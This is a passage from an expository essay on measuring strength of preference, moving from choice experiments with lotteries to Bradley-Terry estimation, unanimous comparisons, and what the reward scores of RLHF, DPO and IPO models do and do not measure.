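The order claim is that a person chooses more reliably when her preference is stronger. To test this, an experimenter needs a measure of strength that doesn't come from how often she chooses each option. He can then check whether that measure and the choice frequencies put the same pairs in the same order. The size claim also requires a single link function that turns the measured gaps in strength into the observed frequencies for every pair.

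### Mosteller and Nogee's dice games

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee ran an early experiment of this kind at Harvard in 1949 and published it in 1951. Moscati describes the design in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen looked at a hand of poker dice and decided whether to bet that they could beat it by rolling five dice. They knew the odds. They received between 2.5 cents and $5.07 if they won and paid 5 cents if they lost. Mosteller and Nogee offered the same bets repeatedly.

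Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond choice*, reproduce the results for one man who had a two-thirds chance of winning. He faced prizes from 7 to 16 cents, each on 14 occasions. He never accepted the bet at 7 cents and always accepted it at 16, and in between he accepted it more often as the prize rose. Mosteller and Nogee estimated that he would accept half the time at 10.6 cents. (He was cautious, since a prize of 2.5 cents would have made the bet fair.)

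They took this even split to mean that he was indifferent, and used it to measure his utility. If 0 cents has a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents has a utility of −1, then

2/3 × u(10.6 cents) − 1/3 = 0,

so the utility of 10.6 cents is 0.5. Bets with other odds gave six more points on his utility curve. Mosteller and Nogee obtained such curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic.

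Mosteller and Nogee defined indifference as an even split, so an even split goes with a utility gap of zero here by definition. The smooth rise in acceptance does support the order claim, because a bigger prize makes the bet better whatever the man's utilities are. But this is evidence from one man and one bet, and they had picked him as an illustration. They estimated the utilities from his choices between bets, so a harder test was whether the curves would predict choices they hadn't used. They tried this with more complicated bets involving two hands, and found the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though generally in the right direction.

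### Predicting consistency from other choices

An analyst who estimates utilities from a set of choices and compares them with the same choices is likely to find agreement even if there is none. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2021), in *Choice consistency and strength of preference*, avoided this by estimating people's utilities from some of their lottery choices and comparing them with the rest.

The same two researchers later showed the danger with a simulation. They had a computer make 170 random choices for each of 93 imaginary people, then fitted a standard model to the choices. When they plotted the choices against the fitted utility gaps, they got a smooth S-shaped curve, as if the imaginary people had chosen more consistently when more was at stake. When they fitted the model to half the choices and plotted the other half, the curve disappeared.

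They then applied the second procedure to 93 real students, who each made 170 decisions about whether to pay 10 cents for a bet. A student saw one red card and two black cards, and won if the next black card was higher than the red one. For example, if the red card was an 8 and the black cards were a 2 and a 4, two of the eight remaining black cards would win. A prize of 40 cents would make the bet fair, but the student might be offered only 24. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered decisions and used it to calculate utility gaps for the even-numbered ones, and vice versa.

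The students chose against the estimated gap nearly half the time when it was close to zero, and almost never when it was very large. Gaps in expected utility also predicted their choices better than gaps in average winnings:

| Measure of the gap | Choices that went against it | Rise in the probability of a consistent choice when the gap grows by 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 27.3% | 0.183% |
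| Average winnings | 36.3% | 0.120% |

The result didn't depend on the formula for utility, and it also held when the researchers expressed the gaps as amounts of money. This is good evidence for the order claim within one type of bet. But the researchers still measured strength from choices, using half of them to predict the other half, so the result won't persuade someone who doubts that choices reveal how much people care.

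In one published exception, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) reported that differences in expected utility had little power to predict inconsistent choices. They suggested that people who face the same choice several times may deliberately mix their answers. If so, a frequency of 60 per cent would show which mixture someone likes, not how strongly she prefers either option. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that the lottery pairs in that experiment were all either very easy or very hard. Once the analysis included whether a pair was easy or hard, there was almost no variation left for differences in expected utility to explain.

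Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran three experiments of their own. In the first, they estimated utilities from 20 lottery pairs and found that people's choices in 37 other pairs were again less consistent when the utility gap was small. They also let people choose a random mixture openly, and rejected the hypothesis that these mixtures matched the frequencies in repeated choices. In the second, they halved all the prizes in some pairs, which shrinks the utility gaps without any need to estimate them. People then left more decisions to a coin toss. In the third, the toss sometimes cost money, and 165 of the 221 participants never paid for one. Some people like to randomise, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason why people's choices vary.

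### Ratings and sums of money

People can also rate the strength of their preferences directly. Butler and colleagues asked 138 people to make 100 choices between lotteries and to show on a slider how much better they thought each chosen lottery was. As the slider moved away from the centre, a caption changed from "slightly better" to "better", "much better" and "very much better". One choice, picked at random, determined each person's pay, but people weren't rewarded for accurate ratings.

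The ratings moved in the expected direction when the experimenters improved one of the lotteries, even when different groups of people rated the original and the improved version, which surprised Butler and colleagues. But many people stopped moving the slider just after the caption changed, so a rating of 52 may mean only that someone had moved it far enough to reach "much better". The ratings are therefore more useful for ranking preferences by strength than for measuring how much they differ.

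Amounts of money offer a finer scale. In a companion study, *On the Measurement of Strength of Preference in Units of Money*, Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014) tried to elicit the monetary value of one risky prospect's advantage over another. Despite extensive attempts to refine the method, the amounts were systematically too high compared with people's later choices. Someone with this bias might put the advantage at £3, but switch to the other prospect for an extra £2. If everyone overstated every advantage by half, the order of the pairs and the ratios between the advantages would stay the same, but they might change if the bias varied from pair to pair.

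Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, compared people's own judgments of strength of preference with utilities for money derived from risky choices. They argued that the two can be reconciled if one analyses the risky choices with prospect theory, which allows people to give too much or too little weight to probabilities. This supports the idea that choices and introspection measure the same thing, but they did not compare introspection with how consistently people choose.

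### Choices against stated valuations

Experimenters have compared choices with valuations since 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that the two often conflict. People might choose a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, yet state a higher value for the second. Researchers usually test for such conflicts by comparing the share of people who choose the safer bet with the share who value it more highly. If the shares differ, the researchers conclude that people lack a stable preference or that one of the methods is biased.

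O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, object that the share of people who choose an option can differ from the share whose stated valuations favour it, even if everyone has one stable preference, because choices and valuations may not be equally noisy. Suppose a lottery is worth $25 to a man, who compares it with a sure $28. His momentary value for the lottery has a standard deviation of $10 when he chooses and $5 when he states a value. He chooses the sure sum 62 per cent of the time, but 73 per cent of the time he states a value below $28. An analyst who assumed equal noise would infer twice as large a difference in value between the options from the second figure as from the first.

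If both kinds of noise are symmetric, a stable preference implies only that the man's two frequencies fall on the same side of one half. For a group, even this can fail unless people's tastes are also spread symmetrically and have nothing to do with how noisy they are. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested these conditions on 323 earlier experiments and on 424 from two studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. The frequencies are shares of people, so they also reflect disagreement. The table gives the percentage of experiments that reject a stable preference:

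| What the test assumes | Earlier experiments | McGranaghan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and valuations are equally noisy | 67% | 55% |
| Noise and tastes are both symmetric and are unrelated | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to tastes | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

The lower rows don't strongly support a stable preference, because the tests are easy to pass. Even the conditions in the second row allow half of all possible combinations of the two shares.

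Individual valuations allow better tests. For each lottery, O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the amount on offer with the average amount that people had said would make the two options equally attractive. When the offer was below that average, 36 per cent chose the safer option, and when it was above, 65 per cent did. The share generally rose with the difference between the offer and the average, as the order claim would predict for a group.

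The agreement was worse for people whose own valuation was close to the offer. An unusually low valuation is probably low partly by chance, so the lottery is probably worth more to someone who gives one than she said. When the offer was below the average valuation, fewer than half of these people should therefore have chosen the safer option, instead of the even split their stated valuations might suggest. In fact, 55 per cent chose it.

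O'Donoghue and colleagues also assumed that tastes and noise are normally distributed, which let them estimate the average preference behind the choices and the average preference behind the valuations. The two differed significantly in about 80 per cent of 84 sets of experiments, but in no consistent direction overall. People appeared more cautious in their choices than in their valuations when they compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, and less cautious when the lottery had three outcomes.

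One stable preference therefore explains most of the group percentages, but not how individuals' answers to the two kinds of question were linked. This conclusion assumes normal curves, which may be wrong because the valuations were lopsided. The preferences behind the two kinds of answer were still correlated, typically at 0.3 to 0.4 or more, and the correlation would be higher after removing the noise.

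### From one kind of option to another

These experiments were all about money, and De Martino's snack experiment also compared like with like. Agreement within one kind of option doesn't show that choice frequencies can be compared across kinds. Suppose the woman's noise scale is 20 cents for drinks and 60 cents for fruit. On the logistic curve, she chooses her favourite with these probabilities:

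| Discount that would make up for the gap | Two drinks | Two fruits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 40 cents | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 60 cents | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Choice frequency agrees perfectly with strength of preference among drinks alone and among fruits alone, but not across the two categories. A 40-cent preference between fruits produces less consistent choices than a 20-cent preference between drinks, so using the same link function to infer strength from frequency in both categories would wrongly rank the 20-cent preference as stronger.

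Even choices about money may differ this much in noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated that choices varied about 1.5 times as much as valuations when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, twice as much when they compared two lotteries, and 3.3 times as much when the lottery had three outcomes. These figures include differences between people, so they measure noise only roughly. But if a third outcome can make choices that much less predictable, we have little reason to expect equal noise for tea and apples, or for jobs and flats.

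A direct test across different kinds of goods would make people choose which of two preferences to give up. An experimenter could give the woman a tea and an apple, then tell her to swap either the tea for coffee or the apple for a pear. If her preference between the drinks is stronger, she should usually give up the apple. She doesn't have to put a price on anything or take a gamble, although the test assumes that the tea is worth the same to her with an apple as with a pear. The experimenter could repeat this with many pairs of preferences to find out how often she keeps the option she chooses more consistently.

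### Is strength just consistency?

Someone who defines strength of preference as consistency of choice would say that no such test could prove the measure wrong. On that definition, the experiments would show only what consistency correlates with, such as higher ratings or larger sums of money.

There is a good case for this definition. The rival measures disagree with choices and sometimes with each other, and no experiment can show which is right without assuming that some measure is trustworthy. Consistency can be measured for any options that a person can choose between repeatedly, including ones she could never price. It can also be used to estimate how likely she is to choose the same way next time. Many researchers who study conflicts between choices and valuations conclude that people construct their preferences as they answer each question. If so, there may be no underlying quantity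 for choice frequencies to misrepresent.

A drawback of this definition is that strength no longer measures how much is at stake. Savage's child always takes the bicycle with the bell, so the preference for the bell is as strong as a preference can be. The doctor who splits her prescriptions evenly has no preference between her two drugs, although one cures three times as many patients. A woman who gets more time to taste two teas may develop a stronger preference without liking either tea any more or less than before. An analyst can accept all this and still predict choices, but if he uses the same numbers to decide whose loss is worse, he is relying on a different meaning of "strength".

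One reason to treat strength of preference as more than choice probability is that people deciding what to give up, what to insure or which of two mistakes would be worse need to know how much they care, not how predictable they are. Another is that the measures agree more than we would expect if each measured something different. Improving a lottery raises both its rating and the chance that people choose it, and utilities estimated from one set of choices predict errors in another. A common cause would explain this, just as agreement between different thermometers suggests that they all respond to temperature. This view can also explain cases where the measures disagree. The child's choice is reliable because the comparison is easy, and that explanation makes sense only if reliability and strength are different things.

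This side has to say what counts as strength when the signs conflict, but it can do so without always favoring the same sign. O'Donoghue and colleagues treat choices and valuations as two noisy measurements and ask whether a single preference could have produced both. I find this approach more convincing than the definition because each measure can be used to correct the other, though it may not yield a single preference that fits both.

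If frequency is evidence, how good it is depends on how much the noise differs between kinds of option. Suppose the noise scale for about two-thirds of all kinds lies within some factor of the typical value, with the rest spread further out along a lognormal curve. If we know nothing else about the woman's preferences, the probability that her preference between the drinks really is the stronger one is:

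| Two-thirds of noise scales lie within a factor of | Drinks 0.9, fruit 0.6 | Drinks 0.7, fruit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 77% |
| 3 | 86% | 68% |
| 5 | 77% | 63% |

Choice frequencies of nine in ten and six in ten would be fairly good evidence of a difference in strength of preference even if the noise varied a great deal, but seven in ten and six in ten would leave considerable doubt. To find out which row applies, experimenters would have to measure the noise for many kinds of option in a common unit, such as cents.

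## What happens when one option wins every time?

Suppose the woman chooses tea over coffee ten times out of ten. No finite utility gap gives a probability of 1 on either the logistic or the normal curve. Yet she may not like tea much better than coffee. People always take Paris with $20 over Paris alone, even though the $20 adds little. Her true probability may also be below 1, since someone with a probability of 0.95 would choose tea ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

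### Why the best-fitting gap is infinite

An analyst who fits a logit model looks for the gap that makes the observed choices most probable. If the gap is g and the noise scale is 1, the probability of ten choices of tea in a row is

(1 / (1 + e^(−g)))^10.

The chance that she picks tea ten times in a row is 28 per cent for a gap of 2, 62 per cent for a gap of 3 and 94 per cent for a gap of 5. A larger gap always fits her choices better, so no gap fits best. Her choices rule out small gaps but set no upper limit. With a gap below 1.05, she would pick tea all ten times less than 5 per cent of the time.

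Frequencies just below 1 give finite but very unstable gaps. If she chooses tea 999 times in a thousand instead of 990, the gap rises from 4.6 to 6.9, so nine choices add 2.3 units. Starting from an even split, she would have to switch about 410 choices to add the same amount. The gap also depends more on which curve is used here, since the same nine choices increase it by half on the logistic curve and by a third on the normal curve.

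Those nine choices may also be mistakes. If she presses the wrong button once in a hundred times, her frequency of choosing tea can't exceed about 0.99 however much she prefers it, and the log-odds then mostly measures how often she presses the wrong button.

### Correcting the counts

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, warn that leaving out unanimous pairs only seems to be the easier way to deal with them. Suppose the true probability is 0.95 for many pairs, and the woman chooses ten times from each. About 60 per cent of the pairs will be unanimous. In the rest, the weaker option will have won at least once, so the better option wins only 88 per cent of the time on average. An analyst who keeps only these pairs will estimate a typical gap of about 1.9 instead of 2.9.

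Another old correction adds a small number, usually one half, to both counts. Ten wins and no losses become 10.5 and 0.5, and the estimated gap is ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.0. A hundred wins and no losses give ln(100.5/0.5) = 5.3. The choice frequency is 1 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the sample size.

A third approach is to assume a prior distribution, which specifies how likely each size of gap is before anyone has seen the choices. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk use a prior for the distance between two options picked at random from the experiment. The table uses a simpler prior, a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and gives the most probable gap given the choices. The last column gives the smallest gap that a 5 per cent test would not reject.

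| Choices, all for tea | Adding 0.5 to each count | Adding 0.1 to each count | Normal prior | Smallest gap not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −2.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Adding one half to each count is equivalent to using a prior that favours moderate gaps. Choosing a prior openly lets other people argue about it. Either way, the estimate can put pairs in the wrong order if the sample sizes differ. With the half-count correction, an option that wins 98 times in 100 gets a gap of 3.7, while one that wins ten times in ten gets 3.0. For unanimous pairs, the last column is a better summary, because it doesn't imply that we know how large the gap is.

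### The condition of Zermelo and Ford

A unanimous pair distorts the estimates less when the woman has also compared both options with others. Suppose she makes ten choices from each pair of drinks. She picks tea over coffee nine times, coffee over cocoa six times, and tea over cocoa every time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model for all 30 choices puts coffee 0.6 above cocoa and tea 3.3 above cocoa. The gap between tea and cocoa is finite because she picked coffee over tea once and cocoa over coffee four times. If tea were infinitely far above cocoa, at least one of those results would be impossible.

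Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 found the general condition, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) recounts. The best-fitting utilities are finite, and unique apart from the choice of zero, exactly when:

however one divides the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten an option in the other group at least once.

The condition is necessary because, if one group won every comparison with the other, an analyst could always improve the fit by raising the utilities of all its members by the same amount. The predictions within each group would stay the same, and the predictions between groups would get better with each increase. The analyst can check the condition by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds if the arrows lead from every option to every other, directly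 or through other options.

If the woman had never picked coffee over tea, tea's estimated utility would be infinite. Her one choice of coffee therefore reduces the estimate from infinity to 3.3. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows what an analyst can still estimate in such cases. If arrows lead from one option to another but not back, the model predicts that the first always wins. Removing those comparisons leaves groups of options, and the gaps between options within each group are finite. Coffee and cocoa, for example, would be 0.41 apart.

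More choices make the condition easier to meet. If the comparisons connect all the options, it is enough for both options in every compared pair to win at least once, which takes at least two choices per pair. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of this happening. For ten options, where the best beats the worst 90 per cent of the time, 72 choices per pair guarantee a probability of at least 95 per cent. If the best beats the worst 99 per cent of the time, the bound requires 746 choices per pair for the same guarantee.

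### Reward models learn from single comparisons

One choice per pair is normal when engineers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each of a language model's responses a numerical score. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, and the engineers adjust the network so that it predicts these choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the score r in place of utility. Each comparison contributes a loss of

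ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))),

and training reduces the average loss. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.11 when the winner is 2.2 ahead, and 0.01 when it is 4.6 ahead. It never reaches zero, so each comparison on its own pushes the scores further apart.

Most pairs are compared only once, so the observed proportion of wins in each is 0 or 1. Many responses occur in only one pair, so no chain of wins leads from the loser back to the winner. If the network stored a separate score for each response, the best-fitting gaps between winners' and losers' scores would all be infinite. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that labels from single comparisons give only the direction of a preference, so the network can learn strength only by generalising from one comparison to another.

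Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a polite response and a curt one, and people prefer the polite one in 900 of them. If the network can't distinguish these pairs in any other way, it has to give them all the same gap, and the best fit is 2.2. This gap reflects a choice frequency across different prompts and often different people, even though politeness may matter a great deal in one pair and hardly at all in another.

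The gap stays finite only because the network can't distinguish the 100 exceptions from the other pairs. In the simplified version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model provides 4,096 of them. With fewer comparisons than features, some set of weights will normally fit every label, and the best-fitting gaps are infinite again. In practice, engineers usually train the whole network, which makes exceptions even easier to memorise.

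They can restrain it with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software to control simulated robots and play Atari games using people's choices between short video clips. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. Such a penalty works like a prior. If it applied directly to the gap, one isolated comparison could give a gap of 1.0, as in the first row of the table, and a penalty a tenth as strong would give 2.6.

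Engineers can also stop training early. Without a penalty, the gap from one isolated comparison eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) explains why stopping early often works. In its example, option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, full training puts it infinitely far above option 1.

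After a single training step from equal scores, however, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of the thousand comparisons and loses to option 3, the scores are proportional to:

| | Wins | Losses | Score after one step | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 269 | 731 | −462 | 0 |
| Option 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

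Option 1 correctly comes first. But the scores of options 2 and 3 are slightly further apart than those of options 1 and 3, even though options 2 and 3 are equally good. As with the half-count correction, the gaps partly reflect how often people compared the options.

### From random answers to bounded objectives

Christiano and colleagues also changed the link function. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because a person's chance of making a mistake doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better. The predicted choice probability becomes

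0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

Under this assumption, the predicted probability of a choice can never exceed 0.95, which limits the damage from a wrong label. If the network gives a response a lead of 10 and the person picks the other one, the loss is only 3 instead of the ordinary 10. Gaps can still become infinite, because a larger gap always fits a single label better. Even a choice frequency of 0.95 now implies an infinite gap. *B-Pref* (2021) later used a similar idea to test training methods, with simulated teachers who give the wrong answer with a fixed probability.

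The problem became more pressing with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The objective includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, and a coefficient τ sets its strength. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that unanimous labels defeat this penalty. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability, the odds of the first response after training are

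e^(gap/τ).

An infinite gap gives infinite odds, whatever the value of τ. A true preference of 0.8 can easily appear as 1 in a small sample, and the trained model would then never give the less preferred response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the older method is less affected because engineers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores from reaching the infinite values that would fit best.

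Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the choice probability itself instead of the log-odds, with the same penalty. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a strong enough penalty always keeps the model near its starting point. For two responses that start out equally likely, the probability that the trained model gives the preferred one is:

| Choice probability | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
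|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three responses, where each pair was compared once and one response beat both others. For every τ they tried, DPO ended up always giving the winning response, while IPO stayed close to the starting model when the penalty was strong.

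The evidence from real language models is less favourable. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO made a model significantly worse at mathematics and common-sense questions, which had little to do with the preference data. The comparisons constrain the model only on the kinds of prompts they contain, so a bounded objective may not protect its other abilities.

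IPO doesn't recover strength from single labels either. Its target is the same finite lead, 1/(2τ), for every pair that people compared once. When people have compared several responses, it uses each response's average chance of winning. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that this average depends on which rivals the engineers sample, so one response's lead over another can change even if nobody's preference between them does.

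Label smoothing also makes the target finite by replacing a label of 1 with a smaller number such as 0.9. The best-fitting gap for an isolated comparison is then ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The choice of 0.9 determines this gap, which is the same whether the person who compared the responses had a strong preference or a weak one.

If people compared the same pairs many times, these methods would also give different estimates of how much more strongly the woman prefers tea to coffee than apples to pears. For IPO, the gap in the table is the change in log-odds between two responses that start out equally likely, with τ = 1.

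| Method | Gap at 0.6 | Gap at 0.9 | Gap at 1 | Ratio of the gaps at 0.9 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | 2.2 | Infinite | 5.4 |
| 10 per cent random answers | 0.45 | 2.8 | Infinite | 6.3 |
| Label smoothing (0.9) | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 4.0 |

Zhu and colleagues proposed adjusting the labels during training instead of in advance. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label part of the way towards the network's prediction. In their experiments with language models, the new label was 30 per cent old label and 70 per cent prediction. If the network gives the winner a probability of 0.6 after the first pass, a label of 1 becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The network learns the right gap for a pair that people have compared often before the labels change much. If they have compared the pair rarely, the label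 moves towards one half first, so the gap stays small.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on reward models with up to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss with adjusted labels kept falling. But a larger reward model had generated the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on human choices that don't fit the formula. The method also needs a stopping point. They prove that, in a simplified version, all the labels would eventually reach one half and the gaps would disappear. For a rarely compared pair, the method replaces an infinite gap with almost no gap, which is safer for training but no better as a measure of strength.

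None of these corrections has become part of the basic method. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues still presents reward learning as maximising the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood, which relies on generalisation, regularisation and the length of training to keep the gaps finite.

### How near-certain labels affect other pairs

A near-certain preference can also distort predictions about pairs that nobody compared. Suppose a model learns about tea and coffee only from comparisons with hot water, and people choose coffee over hot water 98 per cent of the time. The prediction for tea over coffee then depends heavily on small differences in how often tea beats hot water:

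| Tea over hot water | Predicted choice of tea over coffee |
|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

The first and last rows use numbers from an example in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024). (The paper gives 96 per cent for the last prediction, but its formula gives 99.5.) If the true figure is 99 per cent, two training runs could produce the other two figures through random variation alone. The resulting models would fit the training data about equally well but disagree completely about tea and coffee. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity arises with any smooth, symmetric link function that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them.

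They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99 per cent of the examples comparing them. How often the second beat the third varied between data sets, and no example compared the first with the third. As that rate changed, the trained model switched abruptly from almost never choosing one animal to almost always choosing it. The formula didn't predict some of these shifts where they occurred, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

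They conclude that a model that reproduces very strong preferences will predict new pairs less reliably, while weakening those preferences makes the model more stable but less faithful to the data. They suggest that keeping the strong preferences may be better for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and weakening them may be better for a general-purpose model.

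## What do the reward numbers of a comparison-trained model measure?

Suppose regularisation has kept all of a reward model's scores moderate and stable, and the model scores one response 3 and another 1. How engineers train the model and use its scores determines what that difference of 2 measures.

### Every prompt has its own zero

To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and add one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the winner's score minus the loser's. Scores of 3 and 1 give a loss of 0.13, and so do scores of 103 and 101.

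People nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. A poem that scores 8 therefore isn't necessarily better than a computer program that scores 5. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that when the training data compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem with code.

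A single score also isn't the probability that a response is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Engineers who want to block responses when the model's confidence is too low need to first convert the scores into probabilities.

Asking people to compare responses to different prompts could give the rewards for those prompts a common zero. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They also prove that, under fairly general assumptions, labellers pick the better response more often when the prompts differ, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. But labellers would have to decide what it means for, say, a poem to be better than a program.

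### A wrong dose and a misspelt word

The unit of the scores is a bigger problem than their zero point. Sun and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels only if the difference between a labeller's biases towards the two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt. The noise must therefore have the same scale across prompts.

If it isn't, the learned gap for each prompt is the true gap divided by that prompt's noise scale, as in any logit model. Suppose one prompt asks about a medicine, and one of the two responses gives the wrong dose. Another prompt asks for a short letter, and one response contains a misspelt word. The dose matters eight times as much, but most labellers can't check it, while nearly all of them notice the spelling:

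| | Wrong dose | Misspelt word |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 4 | 0.5 |
| Noise scale | 4 | 0.25 |
| Labellers who pick the better response | 73% | 88% |
| Learned gap | 1 | 2 |

The reward model gives the trivial improvement a reward gap twice as large as that of the important one. More labels from the same people would only make these two estimates more precise. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the loss for treating all pairs alike, whatever the difference in quality. A label counts as one win whether the labeller recognised a dangerous dose or a typing error.

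Disagreement among labellers can also shrink the learned reward gap between two answers, for instance if half of them strongly prefer one answer to a political question and half prefer the other.

The learned gap also depends on who the labellers are. If doctors with a noise scale of 1 had labelled the medical prompt, 98 per cent of them would have picked the right dose and the learned gap would have been 4. If half the labellers had been doctors and the other half had a noise scale of 8, 80 per cent would have picked it and the gap would have been 1.4. A company that hires experts for medicine and general workers for everything else therefore changes the unit of its scores from topic to topic.

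Engineers can't work out the unit of the reward numbers from how often labellers are right. In an example from Sun and colleagues, labellers' accuracy rises from 67 to 78 per cent whether engineers find labellers whose judgements are half as noisy or collect responses that differ twice as much.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain unknown even with infinitely many comparisons. They consider a person who watches software act in a series of steps, each of which earns a reward. She compares two series, or parts of them, by their total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The table leaves out rewards for steps that can never occur, which no comparison can reveal:

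| What she compares | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Any parts, with logistic noise of known size | Nothing |
| Complete series, with logistic noise of known size | A constant added to every total, and some of how each total divides between the steps |
| Any parts, without errors | The unit, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Gambles between complete series, without errors | The unit, a constant added to every total, and some of how each total divides between the steps |

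In the second and fourth rows, how the total is divided between steps is uncertain, because one could add a bonus for entering a situation and subtract a matching amount for leaving it. In the first row, she can also compare a single step with doing nothing, which has a total of zero, so even the constant is known.

As with the QR codes, a person's choices reveal more about their preferences if the person sometimes makes errors. Skalse and colleagues warn that this conclusion depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Their theorems also assume that the size of the noise is fixed in advance and is the same for all comparisons.

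Labels for language models don't meet that condition if some prompts are harder to judge than others. Each prompt's scores then have their own unknown unit as well as their own zero. Ratios of gaps are still meaningful within a prompt if all its pairs are equally noisy, but the scores can't show whether correcting the dose matters more than correcting the spelling.

### When order is enough

For many purposes, this doesn't matter. An engineer may generate sixteen responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by ten, or taking their logarithms if they are positive, wouldn't change which response scores highest. In the example, this method picks the right dose and the correct spelling.

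Sun and colleagues conclude that for this kind of use a reward model only needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property. They therefore propose a simpler training method, in which an ordinary classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning are then used as the response's score.

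Such a classifier can get the order right while changing the gaps. Suppose three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 with a noise scale of 1, and people compare every pair equally often. The gaps are 1 and 3 under Bradley-Terry, but 1.3 and 3.8 under the classifier. The classifier's gaps would change again if people compared these responses with different ones.

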